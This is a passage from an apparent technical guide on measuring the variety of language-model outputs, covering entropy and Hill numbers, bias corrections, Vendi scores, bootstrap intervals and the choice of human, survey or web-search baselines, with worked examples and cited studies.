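Guessing would give 50%. All the figures are somewhat inflated because they use whichever cutoff separated the sets best. Embeddings did much better than word counts and came close to people on replies, though people did not do very well on those either. But the embeddings were partly responding to wording. When Tevet and Berant selected a subset in which distinct n-grams carried no information about content, every automatic measure based on a neural network did worse.

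Tevet and Berant also tested how well each measure tracked the temperature at which a model had generated its answers. On all three tasks, distinct n-grams correlated with temperature more strongly than human ratings did (0.76 to 0.91, against 0.69 to 0.81). They took this as a sign that temperature mostly changes the surface form of a text. An evaluator therefore can't validate a measure of diversity in ideas by showing that it rises with temperature, since the measures that do best on this test are among the worst at detecting differences in content.

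The embedding models in that study are now old. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala later compared twelve measures on short sentences that had to use a given set of words, and again found that embedding-based measures beat word overlap. But they judged the measures against GPT-4o's ratings. When five trained annotators judged 70 pairs of sets, GPT-4o agreed with them 80.6% of the time on average, so a measure that matched GPT-4o perfectly could still differ from people on about one pair in five. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that nobody has yet repeated the human test with current embedding models, real users' open-ended prompts and many answers per prompt. Until then, evaluators will have to validate a cutoff on their own data.

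### Answers with several ideas, or none

Some answers offer a list of ideas, and how the evaluator counts them can change the result a great deal. In Schaeffer and colleagues' time metaphors, the river appears in 80.5% of answers and is the first or only image in 76%. The 80.5% figure suits a claim about how often users will see a river, and the 76% figure suits a claim about users who take the first suggestion. If the lists are dropped, the river makes up 85% of the remaining answers. This compares single answers fairly but removes most of the output of some models. If every image is counted, the river makes up 49% of the total, but the models that write the longest lists get the most weight.

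An answer may also contain no idea of the kind the evaluator is counting, for instance if the model asks a question back. Such answers need their own category, separate from ideas that occur only once. In one of Schaeffer and colleagues' analyses, the labeller read 100 answers at a time and kept only ideas that at least ten of them shared. An idea found in nine answers was therefore counted as "unclassifiable", together with answers that had no clear idea. The researchers note that their method couldn't distinguish many small new ideas from variation that fits no category. An evaluator who is measuring variety should keep the rare ideas, because they are part of that variety.

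### A check before using a rule

An evaluator can test a rule in a day or two by having about 200 pairs of answers labelled. The pairs should come from many prompts and cover the whole range of similarity scores, since a random sample from a repetitive model may contain few pairs of different answers. Two people label each pair "same" or "different" using a written definition, without seeing the score, the model's name or each other's labels.

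The next step is to measure how often the two people agree. Raw agreement can mislead when one label is common. If both people label 80% of the pairs "the same", they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two people actually agree on 80% of the pairs, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa this low probably means the definition is too vague, which no cutoff will fix. The two should discuss the pairs they disagreed on, rewrite the definition and label new pairs.

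Once the labels are reliable, the evaluator uses half the pairs to choose a cutoff and the other half to test it. In this invented example, people have labelled 60 of 100 pairs as the same and 40 as different.

| Cosine cutoff | Same pairs above it | Different pairs above it | Correct | Pairs counted as the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 57 of 60 | 22 of 40 | 75% | 79% |
| 0.80 | 46 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 74% | 58% |
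| 0.90 | 24 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 62% | 26% |

The lowest cutoff gets the most pairs right, but it puts the share of matching pairs at 79% when the true figure is 60%. A cutoff of 0.80 is better for estimating that share, because it wrongly matches about as many pairs as it misses.

The cutoff's errors cancel only when the mix of matching and different pairs is similar. If 20% of another model's pairs really match, the same cutoff would count 39% as the same, because it wrongly accepts 30% of the different pairs, which are far more numerous. The evaluator can correct for this by subtracting the rate of false matches from the measured share and dividing by the difference between the rates of true and false matches. Here, (0.393 − 0.30) / (0.767 − 0.30) gives 20%. The correction assumes that the error rates are the same for both models, so it's worth labelling some pairs from each to check this.

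## Measuring variety from a set of answers

Suppose an evaluator collects fifty answers to "Write a metaphor about time", sorts them by image, and finds 40 rivers, 5 thieves, 3 weavers, 1 candle and 1 train. Several formulas turn such counts into a variety score. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to rare ideas, so they can rank two models differently on the same data.

### Modal share

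The modal share is the fraction of samples that express the most common idea, here 40/50 = 0.80. Another fifty answers from the same model would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval shows how far off the observed share might be. For a share *p* among *n* answers, its ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. In the example it runs from 0.67 to 0.89. The simpler textbook interval, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), breaks down for very repetitive models. If all fifty answers were rivers, it would have no width at all, while the Wilson interval would run from 0.93 to 1.

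The evaluator picks the most common idea after seeing the counts, which inflates the modal share when several ideas are about equally common. With one idea at 80% and the next at 10%, the inflation hardly matters. A bigger limitation is that the modal share doesn't reflect how the other ten answers are distributed. It would be 0.80 whether all ten used the image of a thief or each used a different image.

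### Entropy and the effective number

Shannon entropy takes every idea into account. If idea *i* has share *p*ᵢ, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

The river contributes 0.179, the thief 0.230, the weaver 0.169, and the candle and train 0.078 each, for a total of 0.734 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). About three quarters of the total comes from the ten answers that aren't rivers.

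Few people find nats intuitive, so evaluators usually convert entropy to an effective number, *e*^*H*, which is the number of equally common ideas that would have the same entropy. Here it is *e*^0.734 = 2.08. It would be 1 if all fifty answers expressed the same idea and 50 if each expressed a different one.

An effective number near 2 could also come from a model that writes "river" half the time and "thief" the other half. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore read the effective number together with the modal share. That share would be 0.5 for this model, compared with 0.8 in the example. For metaphors about time, they found an effective number of 6.23 when they counted every image in every answer, but 1.86 among the answers that gave a single metaphor.

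Some prompts have more good answers than others. Banayeeanzade and colleagues allow for this by dividing the effective number of valid answers by the number of valid answers that exist. If there were twenty valid answers, the example would score 2.08/20, or about 0.10. The method assumes that all valid answers are equally desirable. It also requires a list of them, and there is no such list for metaphors about time.

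### The chance that two answers match

Another approach is to ask how often two users would get the same idea. With *n*ᵢ answers expressing idea *i*, the estimate is

Σ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)) = (40 × 39 + 5 × 4 + 3 × 2) / (50 × 49) = 0.647.

The candle and the train add nothing because each appears only once. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment would equal the true probability. Adding up the squared shares instead gives 0.654, which is slightly too high because it counts each answer as matching itself.

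The inverse, 1/0.647 = 1.54, is also an effective number, meaning that two answers would match just as often if there were 1.54 equally common ideas. It is lower than 2.08 because squaring the shares gives rare ideas almost no weight.

Both effective numbers are Hill numbers, a family of measures that ecologists use for species diversity. The Hill number of order *q* is (Σ *p*ᵢ^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*)), and a higher order gives rare ideas less weight. At orders 1 and infinity, the table uses the formula's limits.

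| Order | What it amounts to | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | number of ideas seen | 5 |
| 1 | *e* to the power of the entropy | 2.08 |
| 2 | inverse of the sum of squared shares | 1.53 |
| infinity | inverse of the modal share | 1.25 |

One paper could report "five ideas" and another "1.25 effective ideas" for the same fifty answers. None of the four values measures how different the ideas are from one another. If a stream and a brook replaced the thief and the weaver, all four values would stay the same, though most readers would find the set more repetitive.

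### Why the plain entropy estimate is too low

Suppose a model writes "river" half the time and "thief" half the time, so its true entropy is ln 2, or 0.693. If an evaluator takes only two samples, half the time they match and the estimated entropy is 0, and half the time they differ and it is 0.693. The average estimate is 0.347, half the true value. More samples shrink the error, but the average estimate stays too low. *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) points out that the observed shares are unbiased and that the bias appears when they go into the entropy formula. Part of the bias comes from ideas too rare to appear in the sample, which contribute nothing to the estimate.

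The Miller-Madow correction adds (*k* − 1)/(2*n*), where *k* is the number of ideas observed. In the example it adds 4/100, giving 0.774 nats and an effective number of 2.17. The correction is only first-order because the next terms depend on the true probabilities, which the evaluator doesn't know. In the two-sample case above, it would raise the average estimate from 0.347 to 0.472, still well short of 0.693. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) notes that both the plain and corrected estimates are unreliable unless the sample is much larger than the number of categories. Fifty answers are probably enough for a model with five ideas but not for one with a hundred.

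A stronger correction, by Chao and Shen, uses the ideas that appeared only once to estimate how much of the distribution the sample has missed. In the example, the estimated coverage, which is the total probability of the ideas already seen, is 0.96 (the next part explains why). The method multiplies every share by 0.96, then divides each idea's term in the entropy formula by the chance that an idea with that share would appear at least once in fifty answers. This gives extra weight to the rare ideas that appeared, to compensate for those that didn't. The result is 0.847 nats, or an effective number of 2.33.

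McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, tested these estimates on five models' answers to factual questions, with the answers grouped by meaning. They computed entropy from ten answers and compared it with a reference value based on 100 answers and the models' own probabilities. On a set of biomedical questions, the mean squared error across models was 1.64 to 2.04 for the plain estimate, 0.96 to 1.31 for Chao and Shen's, and 0.69 to 0.83 for their own variant, which also uses the similarities between answers to estimate the number of meanings. The reference value also comes from a finite sample, so the true errors may be somewhat larger.

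The bias matters most in comparisons. It is larger for a model with many ideas than for one with few, so small samples make varied and repetitive models seem closer in variety than they are. Using more prompts doesn't remove the bias. A thousand prompts with ten answers each would give a precise average that is still too low. The match probability avoids most of this problem because its estimate is unbiased and missing a rare idea barely affects it. *Generalization of the Partitioning of Shannon Diversity*, a paper on measuring biodiversity, likewise finds that missed species distort entropy more than measures based on squared shares.

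### Ideas that have not appeared yet

The number of ideas seen only once suggests how many are still missing. If most ideas in a sample occurred once, more sampling would probably turn up new ones, but if every idea occurred many times, there may be few left to find. The Good-Turing estimate puts the probability that the next answer expresses an unseen idea at about *f*₁/*n*, where *f*₁ is the number of ideas that occurred exactly once and *n* is the number of answers. Here it is 2/50 = 0.04, which leaves 0.96 for the ideas already seen.

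This figure is rough, because another fifty answers from the same model could easily contain no singletons, or four, which would put the estimate anywhere from 0 to 0.08. The formula also fails when all fifty answers differ, because it puts the coverage at zero. In that case, McCabe and colleagues switch to an estimate based on similarities.

The Chao1 estimate goes further and puts a number on the ideas that exist. It uses *f*₁ and *f*₂, the number of ideas that occurred exactly twice. One version, given in *Exploring the impact of clonal definition on B-cell diversity*, a study of immune cells, is

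*k* + *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) / (2(*f*₂ + 1)) = 5 + (2 × 1)/(2 × 1) = 6.

Another version multiplies the added term by (*n* − 1)/*n* and gives 5.98. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* describes Chao1 as a lower bound, and the true number can be far higher. Suppose the model gives "river" 80% of the time, "thief" 10% and "weaver" 6%, and spreads the last 4% evenly over 200 other images. Fifty answers would contain two singletons on average, and the same rare image would almost never appear twice, as in the example's sample. Chao1 would estimate six ideas when there are 203.

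Estimates of the effective numbers are much more accurate. For that 203-idea model, the true value of *e*^*H* is 2.5, not far from the estimate of 2.08, and the true inverse match probability is 1.53, almost exactly what the sample gives. An evaluator with fifty answers can therefore learn a good deal about how concentrated a model's answers are but very little about how many ideas it could produce.

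Estimates of unseen ideas are also fragile because they depend on a few labels. If the answer labelled "train" should have been labelled "river", the counts become 41, 5, 3 and 1, the Good-Turing estimate falls to 0.02, and Chao1 falls from 6 to 4. Anyone reporting these estimates should reread every answer that is the only one with its label.

### Measures that need no categories

Sorting answers by idea requires many judgments that other people might make differently. Some measures avoid this sorting by using the similarity of each pair of answers, most often the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

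Mean pairwise similarity, *c̄*, is the average over all pairs of distinct answers. Rao's quadratic entropy, *Q*, averages the dissimilarity, here 1 minus the cosine, over all *n*² ordered pairs, including each answer paired with itself. Those self-pairs have a dissimilarity of zero and make up 1/*n* of the total, so

*Q* = ((*n* − 1)/*n*)(1 − *c̄*), and *c̄* = 1 − (*n*/(*n* − 1))*Q*.

Schaeffer and colleagues found an average *Q* of 0.191 across their models and topics, with fifty answers per model. That corresponds to a mean similarity *c̄* of 1 − (50/49) × 0.191 = 0.805. With only ten answers, the same mean similarity would give a *Q* of about 0.176, so comparisons between samples of different sizes should use *c̄*.

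These measures are closely related to the ones based on counts. If an evaluator sets the similarity to 1 for two answers with the same idea and 0 otherwise, *c̄* is the match probability, 0.647 in the example. The inverse of the match probability is an effective number, but 1 − *c̄* isn't. Under the same rule and with many samples, 1 − *c̄* is 0.5 for two equally common ideas, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight, so each doubling of the number of ideas raises it less than the last.

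Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that would double each time. The evaluator puts all the pairwise similarities in an *n* × *n* table *K*, with ones on the diagonal, and computes the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the whole set lies along one of *n* perpendicular directions. They add up to 1, so they can replace the shares in the entropy formula:

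Vendi score = exp(−Σ *λ*ᵢ ln *λ*ᵢ).

If every similarity is either 0 or 1, the eigenvalues in the example are 0.80, 0.10, 0.06, 0.02, 0.02 and 45 zeros, and the Vendi score equals the effective number, 2.08. Cosines between embeddings also work, but scores from a language-model judge may not, because they can produce negative eigenvalues, which the formula doesn't allow. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the method to the other Hill numbers, so an evaluator can choose how much weight to give rare answers.

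Friedman and Dieng interpret a Vendi score of *m* as the diversity of *m* completely dissimilar items. The embeddings of answers to one prompt are never completely dissimilar. If fifty answers all expressed different ideas and every pair had the typical cosine similarity of 0.7, the Vendi score would be only about 5.8. For sixteen such answers, it would be about 3.9. A Vendi score based on embeddings therefore isn't a count of ideas, and two scores are comparable only if they come from the same number of answers and the same embedding model.

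Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, applied several of these measures to versions of the open model Olmo 3, with sixteen answers per prompt. From the base model to the final assistants, the mean cosine distance (1 − *c̄*) fell from 0.32 to about 0.12 and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, while a measure of varied wording stayed level or rose. They conclude that the assistants lost variety in meaning but kept it in wording. The drop on both embedding measures is large, but a Vendi score of 1.8 doesn't mean that the assistants had fewer than two ideas per prompt, because sixteen answers that were all 0.12 apart would score about 1.9 however many ideas a reader found in them.

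Friedman and Dieng note that the Vendi score is the effective rank of the similarity table, so the two use the same formula. Schaeffer and colleagues compute effective rank differently. They first subtract the average of all the answers' vectors, then divide the remaining eigenvalues by their total. This measures the number of directions in which answers scatter around the average, regardless of how far. Their participation ratio, (Σ *λ*ᵢ)²/Σ *λ*ᵢ², has the same purpose but gives less weight to minor directions.

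### Sets that look alike on one measure

Here are two invented sets of fifty answers. The mixed set has the counts from the example, with a cosine of 0.9 between answers that share an idea and 0.7 between answers that don't. In the rephrased set, all fifty answers are loose rephrasings of "time is a river", and every pair has a cosine of 0.83.

| Measure | Mixed set (five ideas) | Rephrased set (one idea) |
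|---|---|---|
| Modal share | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Effective number of ideas | 2.08 | 1.00 |
| Mean similarity | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Rao's *Q* | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Vendi score | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Effective rank, after subtracting the average | 25 | 49 |

Mean similarity and Rao's *Q* can't distinguish the sets. Schaeffer and colleagues make the same point about real answers, where a set with one dominant idea and a long tail of others can have the same average similarity as a set of mild rephrasings. The Vendi score and effective rank do distinguish the sets, but they give the single-idea set the higher diversity score because its rephrasings differ from one another in many small, unrelated ways, and each difference counts as another direction.

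Real data can show the same reversal. Among the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, "time" had the lowest Rao's *Q* within each model, so it looked the least diverse. But it ranked second most diverse by effective rank and most diverse by participation ratio. The researchers explain that the answers stay close to the river but scatter around it in many directions. They prefer Rao's *Q* for ranking topics by repetitiveness, because repetitiveness is a matter of how tightly the answers cluster. Their labels support that choice, because "time" was also the second most concentrated topic by modal share and by effective number of ideas.

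Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures. They split diversity into three components: the number of categories, how evenly items are spread over them, and how far apart the categories are. For each component, they built five datasets in which only that component increased, then checked whether each measure put the datasets in the right order. No measure responded to one component alone. On sentences from Wikipedia, the rank correlation with the correct order, averaged over the components, was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for Graph Entropy, which builds a network out of the texts and measures its structure. Mean pairwise distance did worse than both, and the researchers advise against using it.

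Their advice may not carry over to repeated answers. Each dataset had 10,000 sentences on 10 to 50 topics, but an evaluator here has perhaps fifty answers to one prompt, most of them about rivers. Mean pairwise distance also did considerably better with one of the other embedding models. For claims about ideas, it seems safest to label the answers and report the modal share with an effective number. Embedding measures can then serve as a check, or as a substitute when there are too many answers to label.

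### Averaging over prompts

With many prompts, the evaluator should compute each measure separately for every prompt and then average the results. Pooling the answers first would make almost any model look varied. A model that gave a different fixed answer to each of 100 prompts would have a pooled effective number of 100, even though repeating a prompt would never produce a new answer. Pooling answers from several models causes a similar problem, because it mixes each model's own variety with the differences between models.

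There is more than one way to average effective numbers. Suppose one prompt has an effective number of 1 and another has 9. Their ordinary average is 5. Averaging their entropies and converting the result back to an effective number gives 3. If the effective numbers are inverse match probabilities, averaging the probabilities and then inverting gives 1.8. This last figure suits a claim about how often two users who ask the same question will get the same idea, because it comes from the average chance of a match. A paper should state which average it uses and show the spread across prompts, because a mean of 5 describes neither prompt.

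### Intervals from whole prompts

An interval for the average has to reflect the choice of prompts as well as the randomness of the answers. Fifty answers to one prompt aren't fifty independent pieces of evidence about prompts in general. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a standard formula from survey research for the cost of such clustering. With *n* answers per prompt, the variance is larger by a factor of

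1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1),

where *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. If *ρ* is 0.2 and there are fifty answers per prompt, the factor is 10.8. Five thousand answers then carry as much information about the average as 463 independent ones, and the correct interval is 3.3 times as wide as one that ignores the clustering. Real evaluations can show gaps of this size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) compared the two calculations on two popular tests, where related questions formed the clusters, and found that the correct standard errors could be more than three times as large.

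The bootstrap gives an interval without a formula for the variance. For 100 prompts, it works as follows:

1. Compute the measure for each prompt from all of its answers.
2. Draw 100 prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Average the measure over the drawn prompts.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

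To compare two models, the evaluator computes the difference in variety between their answers to each prompt, then resamples these differences. This way, prompts that make every model repetitive don't add noise to the comparison. If some prompts paraphrase one another or share a topic, the evaluator should resample them as a group.

Resampling the individual answers within a prompt is riskier. It creates exact copies, which have a cosine of 1 with each other, so with fifty answers it would raise an average similarity of 0.805 to about 0.809. It distorts entropy more, because any idea that occurred only once has a 36% chance of being left out of a resample, which adds to the estimate's existing downward bias.

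Intervals also become unreliable with few prompts. *GYROval* mentions about fifty clusters as a common minimum for the usual formulas, and says that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8 to 12%. Schaeffer and colleagues had twelve topics and used intervals based on the *t* distribution, which are wider for small samples. If the modal share varies across topics with a standard deviation of 0.2, such an interval extends about 0.13 on either side of the mean with twelve topics and 0.04 with a hundred.

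For individual topics, they instead used the jackknife, which leaves out one of their fifteen models at a time and calculates an interval from the changes in the result. That interval shows how much the result depends on which models they tested, while the interval over topics shows how much it depends on which topics they chose. Neither interval accounts for mistakes in deciding which answers are the same. If a labeller merges "tide" into "river" on every prompt, the average will be wrong by about the same amount in every resample, and the interval will be just as narrow.

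## Choosing what to compare the result with

An effective number of 2.08 for fifty metaphors about time can't show whether fifty people's metaphors would vary more, even if it looks low. Calling a model's variety low implies a comparison, and the baseline determines which claims the result can support. Comparing the model with a fair die can show that it is bad at choosing at random. Comparing it with people's answers to the same prompts can show that it is less varied than they are. A dataset can show how well the model imitates a particular population, and a web search can show what users miss by asking a chatbot instead. To claim that post-training narrowed a model, an evaluator needs to compare it with its base model.

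*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses when a question should have several valid answers, which is a sensible first step. If a question has only one valid answer, a model that always gives it has the right amount of variety.

### Known probabilities

Coin flips, die rolls and random numbers have the simplest baseline because the correct probabilities are easy to work out. NoveltyBench includes the prompt "Roll a make-believe 20-sided die", and the paper prints five of GPT-4o's answers: 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. Five rolls of a fair die would be this close together only about 1% of the time, but the researchers picked this example to illustrate the problem, so it may not be typical.

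The evaluator has to calculate the ideal result for the same number of samples. Ten rolls of a fair 20-sided die contain about eight different numbers on average, so a model that gave ten different numbers in every set of ten wouldn't be imitating a die.

People are also poor at imitating a fair 20-sided die. Eight people who answered the same prompt gave 17, 18, 9, 20, 7, 20, 19 and 13. Five of these are 17 or higher, which would happen with a fair die only about 1% of the time. So a model can be a poor random number generator and still be no worse than people. For most open questions, equal probabilities aren't a sensible goal. A model that recommended every car on the market equally often would be useless to someone who wanted a good one.

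### People answering the same prompts

NoveltyBench's 100 hand-picked prompts ask for random choices, facts with many correct answers, creative writing and opinions. Eight of the paper's authors each answered every prompt. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues compared these eight answers with eight from each of three models, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, and found that the people's answers were more diverse. The paper shows the human score only as a dashed line on a chart, so the gap is hard to quote exactly.

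Some of the printed answers show how large the difference between the model and people can be. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times, while the eight people named eight different cars. When asked for a winner of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani four times out of five. Two of the eight people named her, and the other six each named a different mathematician. From these small samples, the estimated chance that two answers to the Fields Medal question match is 60% for GPT-4o and about 4% for the people.

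The researchers treat the human score as an approximate lower bound, because eight people from one institution are probably more alike than people in general. But the score could also be too high, because the eight were writing for their own diversity benchmark and may have avoided obvious answers. For example, one suggested "Greg" as a name for a filly, and another answered the question about 2023 with a 2025 Rivian.

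The conclusion also depends on whether the baseline is a group or an individual. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a person asked repeatedly for the best car will probably keep giving the same answer, so a model that always names the RAV4 is about as consistent as an individual. A group is the right baseline if the worry is that millions of users will get the same recommendation. To test whether a model is less inventive than a person, the evaluator should instead have each person write several answers and keep the model's earlier answers in the conversation, since the person can see theirs. When the researchers kept each model's previous answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, all three models roughly matched the eight people.

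More variety doesn't necessarily mean better answers. NoveltyBench's utility score rates the quality of each new answer from 1 to 10, counts repeats as zero, and gives later answers less weight because the user may have stopped asking. Over ten samples, the small model Llama 3.2-1B gave 6.74 distinct answers on average and GPT-4o gave 2.88, but GPT-4o had the higher utility, 3.27 against 2.81. A comparison with people should also check quality, because a model could match their variety by writing nonsense.

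### Data the model is meant to imitate

A model that plays survey respondents has a definite target, and its answers can vary too little or too much. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) define the collision ratio as the chance that two of the model's answers match, divided by the chance that two answers from the target match. A ratio of 1 means the amount of variety is right, and a higher ratio means the model repeats itself too much. A ratio below 1 means the model is more varied than its target, which they call over-dispersion.

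Suppose people choose "river" 80% of the time and "thief" 20%, so that two randomly chosen answers match 68% of the time. A model that chooses each answer half the time has a ratio of 0.50/0.68, or 0.74. One that chooses "river" 95% of the time has a ratio of 0.905/0.68, or 1.33.

Skobelev and colleagues derive a formula for why models trained on limited data can err either way. Let **p** be the target's probabilities and **b** the model's average error on each of them over many training runs. Then

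average match probability of the model − match probability of the target = variance + |**b**|² + 2 **p** · **b**,

where the variance measures how much the model's probabilities change from one run to another. The first two terms can't be negative. If half the runs give "river" a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.7, the model is right on average, but two answers from the same run match 70% of the time instead of 68%. The last term is negative if the model gives too little probability to the target's common answers. An untrained model does this because it spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary. On an artificial language with 1,024 tokens, such models started with an average ratio of about 0.24.

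The researchers also tested four small assistant models on questions from the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a person by traits such as age, sex and education, then gave a question with lettered options. The researchers read each option's probability directly from the model instead of drawing samples, and compared the result with real respondents in the same demographic group. Three models had median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, depending on the survey. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to the right level, at 0.99 to 1.10.

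Even a ratio of 1 doesn't mean the answers are right. If 70% of a group supports a policy but only 30% of the model's answers do, two answers picked at random from the group match 58% of the time, and so do two from the model.

Fine-tuning, or further training, on real people's answers improved the models. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four had median ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer examples could make the ratios worse, and Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on the General Social Survey rose to 2.22 at one point. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two match probabilities is at most the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A model whose distribution is close enough to the target must therefore also have about the right variety.

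Their evidence of over-dispersion in real models comes from programming. They had each model write 32 programs per problem and compared the programs' structure with that of human solutions. Both Qwen models' programs were more varied than the human ones, with median ratios of 0.74 and 0.84. But the software could parse only 43% and 14% of the models' outputs, and the researchers excluded the rest. The human solutions had also passed the contest's tests, while the models' programs only had to parse. Incorrect programs can differ in more ways than correct ones, so some of the extra variety may come from errors.

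### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers call a set of simulated respondents a silicon sample. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the idea to Argyle and colleagues, who showed that a language model prompted with demographic details could reproduce overall patterns in American political surveys. A simulation can get such patterns right and still have too little disagreement among its respondents.

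*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that simulated respondents' answers to the World Values Survey always varied less than real ones, keeping only about 24% of the variance overall. The loss differed by item, and among those for Singapore, the one on homosexuality kept the most variance, 66% to 70% depending on the sampling method. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* compared 15 models with seven real surveys and, according to Skobelev and colleagues, found the same loss of variance. Its prompts gave the models little information about each respondent, so richer descriptions might preserve more of the variance.

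According to *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026), models greatly reduce the spread of well-being but largely preserve its relation to social and economic position. Such compressed data may still help a researcher guess which groups are the most mixed, but they give poor estimates of how large the differences are.

A simulation can also match the spread of answers on every question and still contain unrealistic people. Suppose half the public supports higher taxes, half supports more welfare spending, and these are mostly the same people. A model could get both figures right but pair the answers at random. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tested how well simulated respondents covered the range of real ones. No model did as well as a human sample. In the main settings, every model did worse than a simple baseline that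 drew each answer independently of the respondent's other answers. A statistical method that also accounted for how the answers go together beat every model in every setting.

These two baselines presumably need real survey data, and people often use simulated respondents to avoid collecting it. The baselines are still a useful check. If a simple formula fitted to an old survey represents the public better than a language model does, the model's output shouldn't replace a new survey.

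### A web search

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared 27 models' answers on 155 topics, including democracy, K-pop and the Falklands War, with the text of the top 40 Google results for each topic's name. They put each topic into 200 prompt templates, such as "write me an essay about" the topic, and collected about 1.7 million answers. They used a language model to split the answers into about 70 million claims, then grouped claims that entailed each other. For each model and topic, they calculated the effective number of claims from the entropy.

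Samples of equal size understate how much more varied one source is than another, so Wright and colleagues estimated each sample's coverage and cut the samples down to the lowest coverage of any model. The search results often had even lower coverage, and the researchers left those as they were, which probably understates the variety of search.

Search averaged 3,110 effective claims per topic, and GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621. Search was therefore at least 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, or GPT-5 at least 15.7% less diverse than search. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reverses the comparison and describes GPT-5's answers as at least 18.7% less varied. Digital Trends repeated the error.

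Most models were much further behind search. The study's regression puts a typical model that answers from memory at about 940 effective claims. Giving a model passages from web pages added about 660, while search was about 2,170 higher than memory alone, give or take 1,180. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had more than five times the effective number of GPT-4o, so the best models were catching up quickly. It was the newest model in the study, and later models may have overtaken search. An earlier version of the paper, *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, reported that "nearly all" models were less diverse than search, while the current version reports that every system was. The current version uses a search from January 2026, so how the best models compare with search may depend on when and how the researchers searched.

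The result is good evidence that forty web pages contain a wider range of claims than 200 answers from one model, but weaker evidence about what users learn. Two people who search for "democracy" from the same country will probably get much the same list and may both read only the first page, while two people who ask a chatbot will get separately generated answers. A better test of what users learn would compare the pages that different people open with the answers that different people receive. It would also check accuracy, because a false claim on a web page adds as much variety as a true one.

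### What makes a comparison unfair

**Length.** Longer texts have room for more claims. Wright and colleagues capped each answer at 2,100 tokens to match the median web page, which has 2,132. But a few very long pages raised the average to 12,836. Forty pages of that average length come to about 513,000 tokens per topic, while 200 answers can total at most 420,000. Equal coverage corrects for part of this difference. Length can also affect whether software classifies two answers as equivalent. NoveltyBench's classifier was trained on pairs of model answers, which tend to be full sentences, but many of the human answers were a single word or number, so its error rate may differ between the two.

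**Instructions.** People told to be original will give more varied answers than people who are simply asked to answer. The crowdworkers in Tevet and Berant's study tried to make their five responses as different as possible, so they would be an unfair baseline for a model that received only the plain prompt. The model and the people should see the same wording, and the people should not be told that the study is about variety.

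**Web pages and composed answers.** Forty web pages have many authors who wrote for different purposes, such as selling something or reporting news, while chatbot answers are mostly explanations written on request. Some of the difference in variety may therefore come from the kind of text. Encyclopedia entries or student essays on the same topics would be a closer match, though they wouldn't show what a search user sees. Differences in phrasing could matter too. Wright and colleagues checked their method and found that about 14% of the claims it left ungrouped should have been in an existing group. If it missed more matches among web pages, whose wording probably varies more, the study would overstate their variety. The researchers also found search more diverse than the models when they compared whole texts by cosine similarity.

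**Human text written with AI.** Skobelev and colleagues cite studies in which AI assistance made people's stories and essays more alike. If crowdworkers now paste in a chatbot's answers, the human baseline will be too narrow, and the model's answers will seem more varied by comparison than they should. Wright and colleagues warn that if AI-written text comes to dominate the web pages that models draw on, giving models those pages may no longer make their answers more varied. The search baseline would presumably narrow too. Text from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, avoids most of this problem but can't cover recent topics. For those, the evaluator can have people write under supervision.

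The dispute over *Artificial Hivemind* is also partly about a missing human baseline. The table lists some common claims and the baseline each one needs.

| Claim | Baseline needed | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't choose at random | The exact probabilities, for the same number of draws | Assuming that people choose at random |
| The model is less varied than people | Many people who answer the same prompt under the same instructions | Using people who were trying to be original |
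| The model can stand in for a population | Real respondents' complete sets of answers | Checking only averages, or one question at a time |
| Post-training narrowed the model | The base model it came from | Using a different developer's model |
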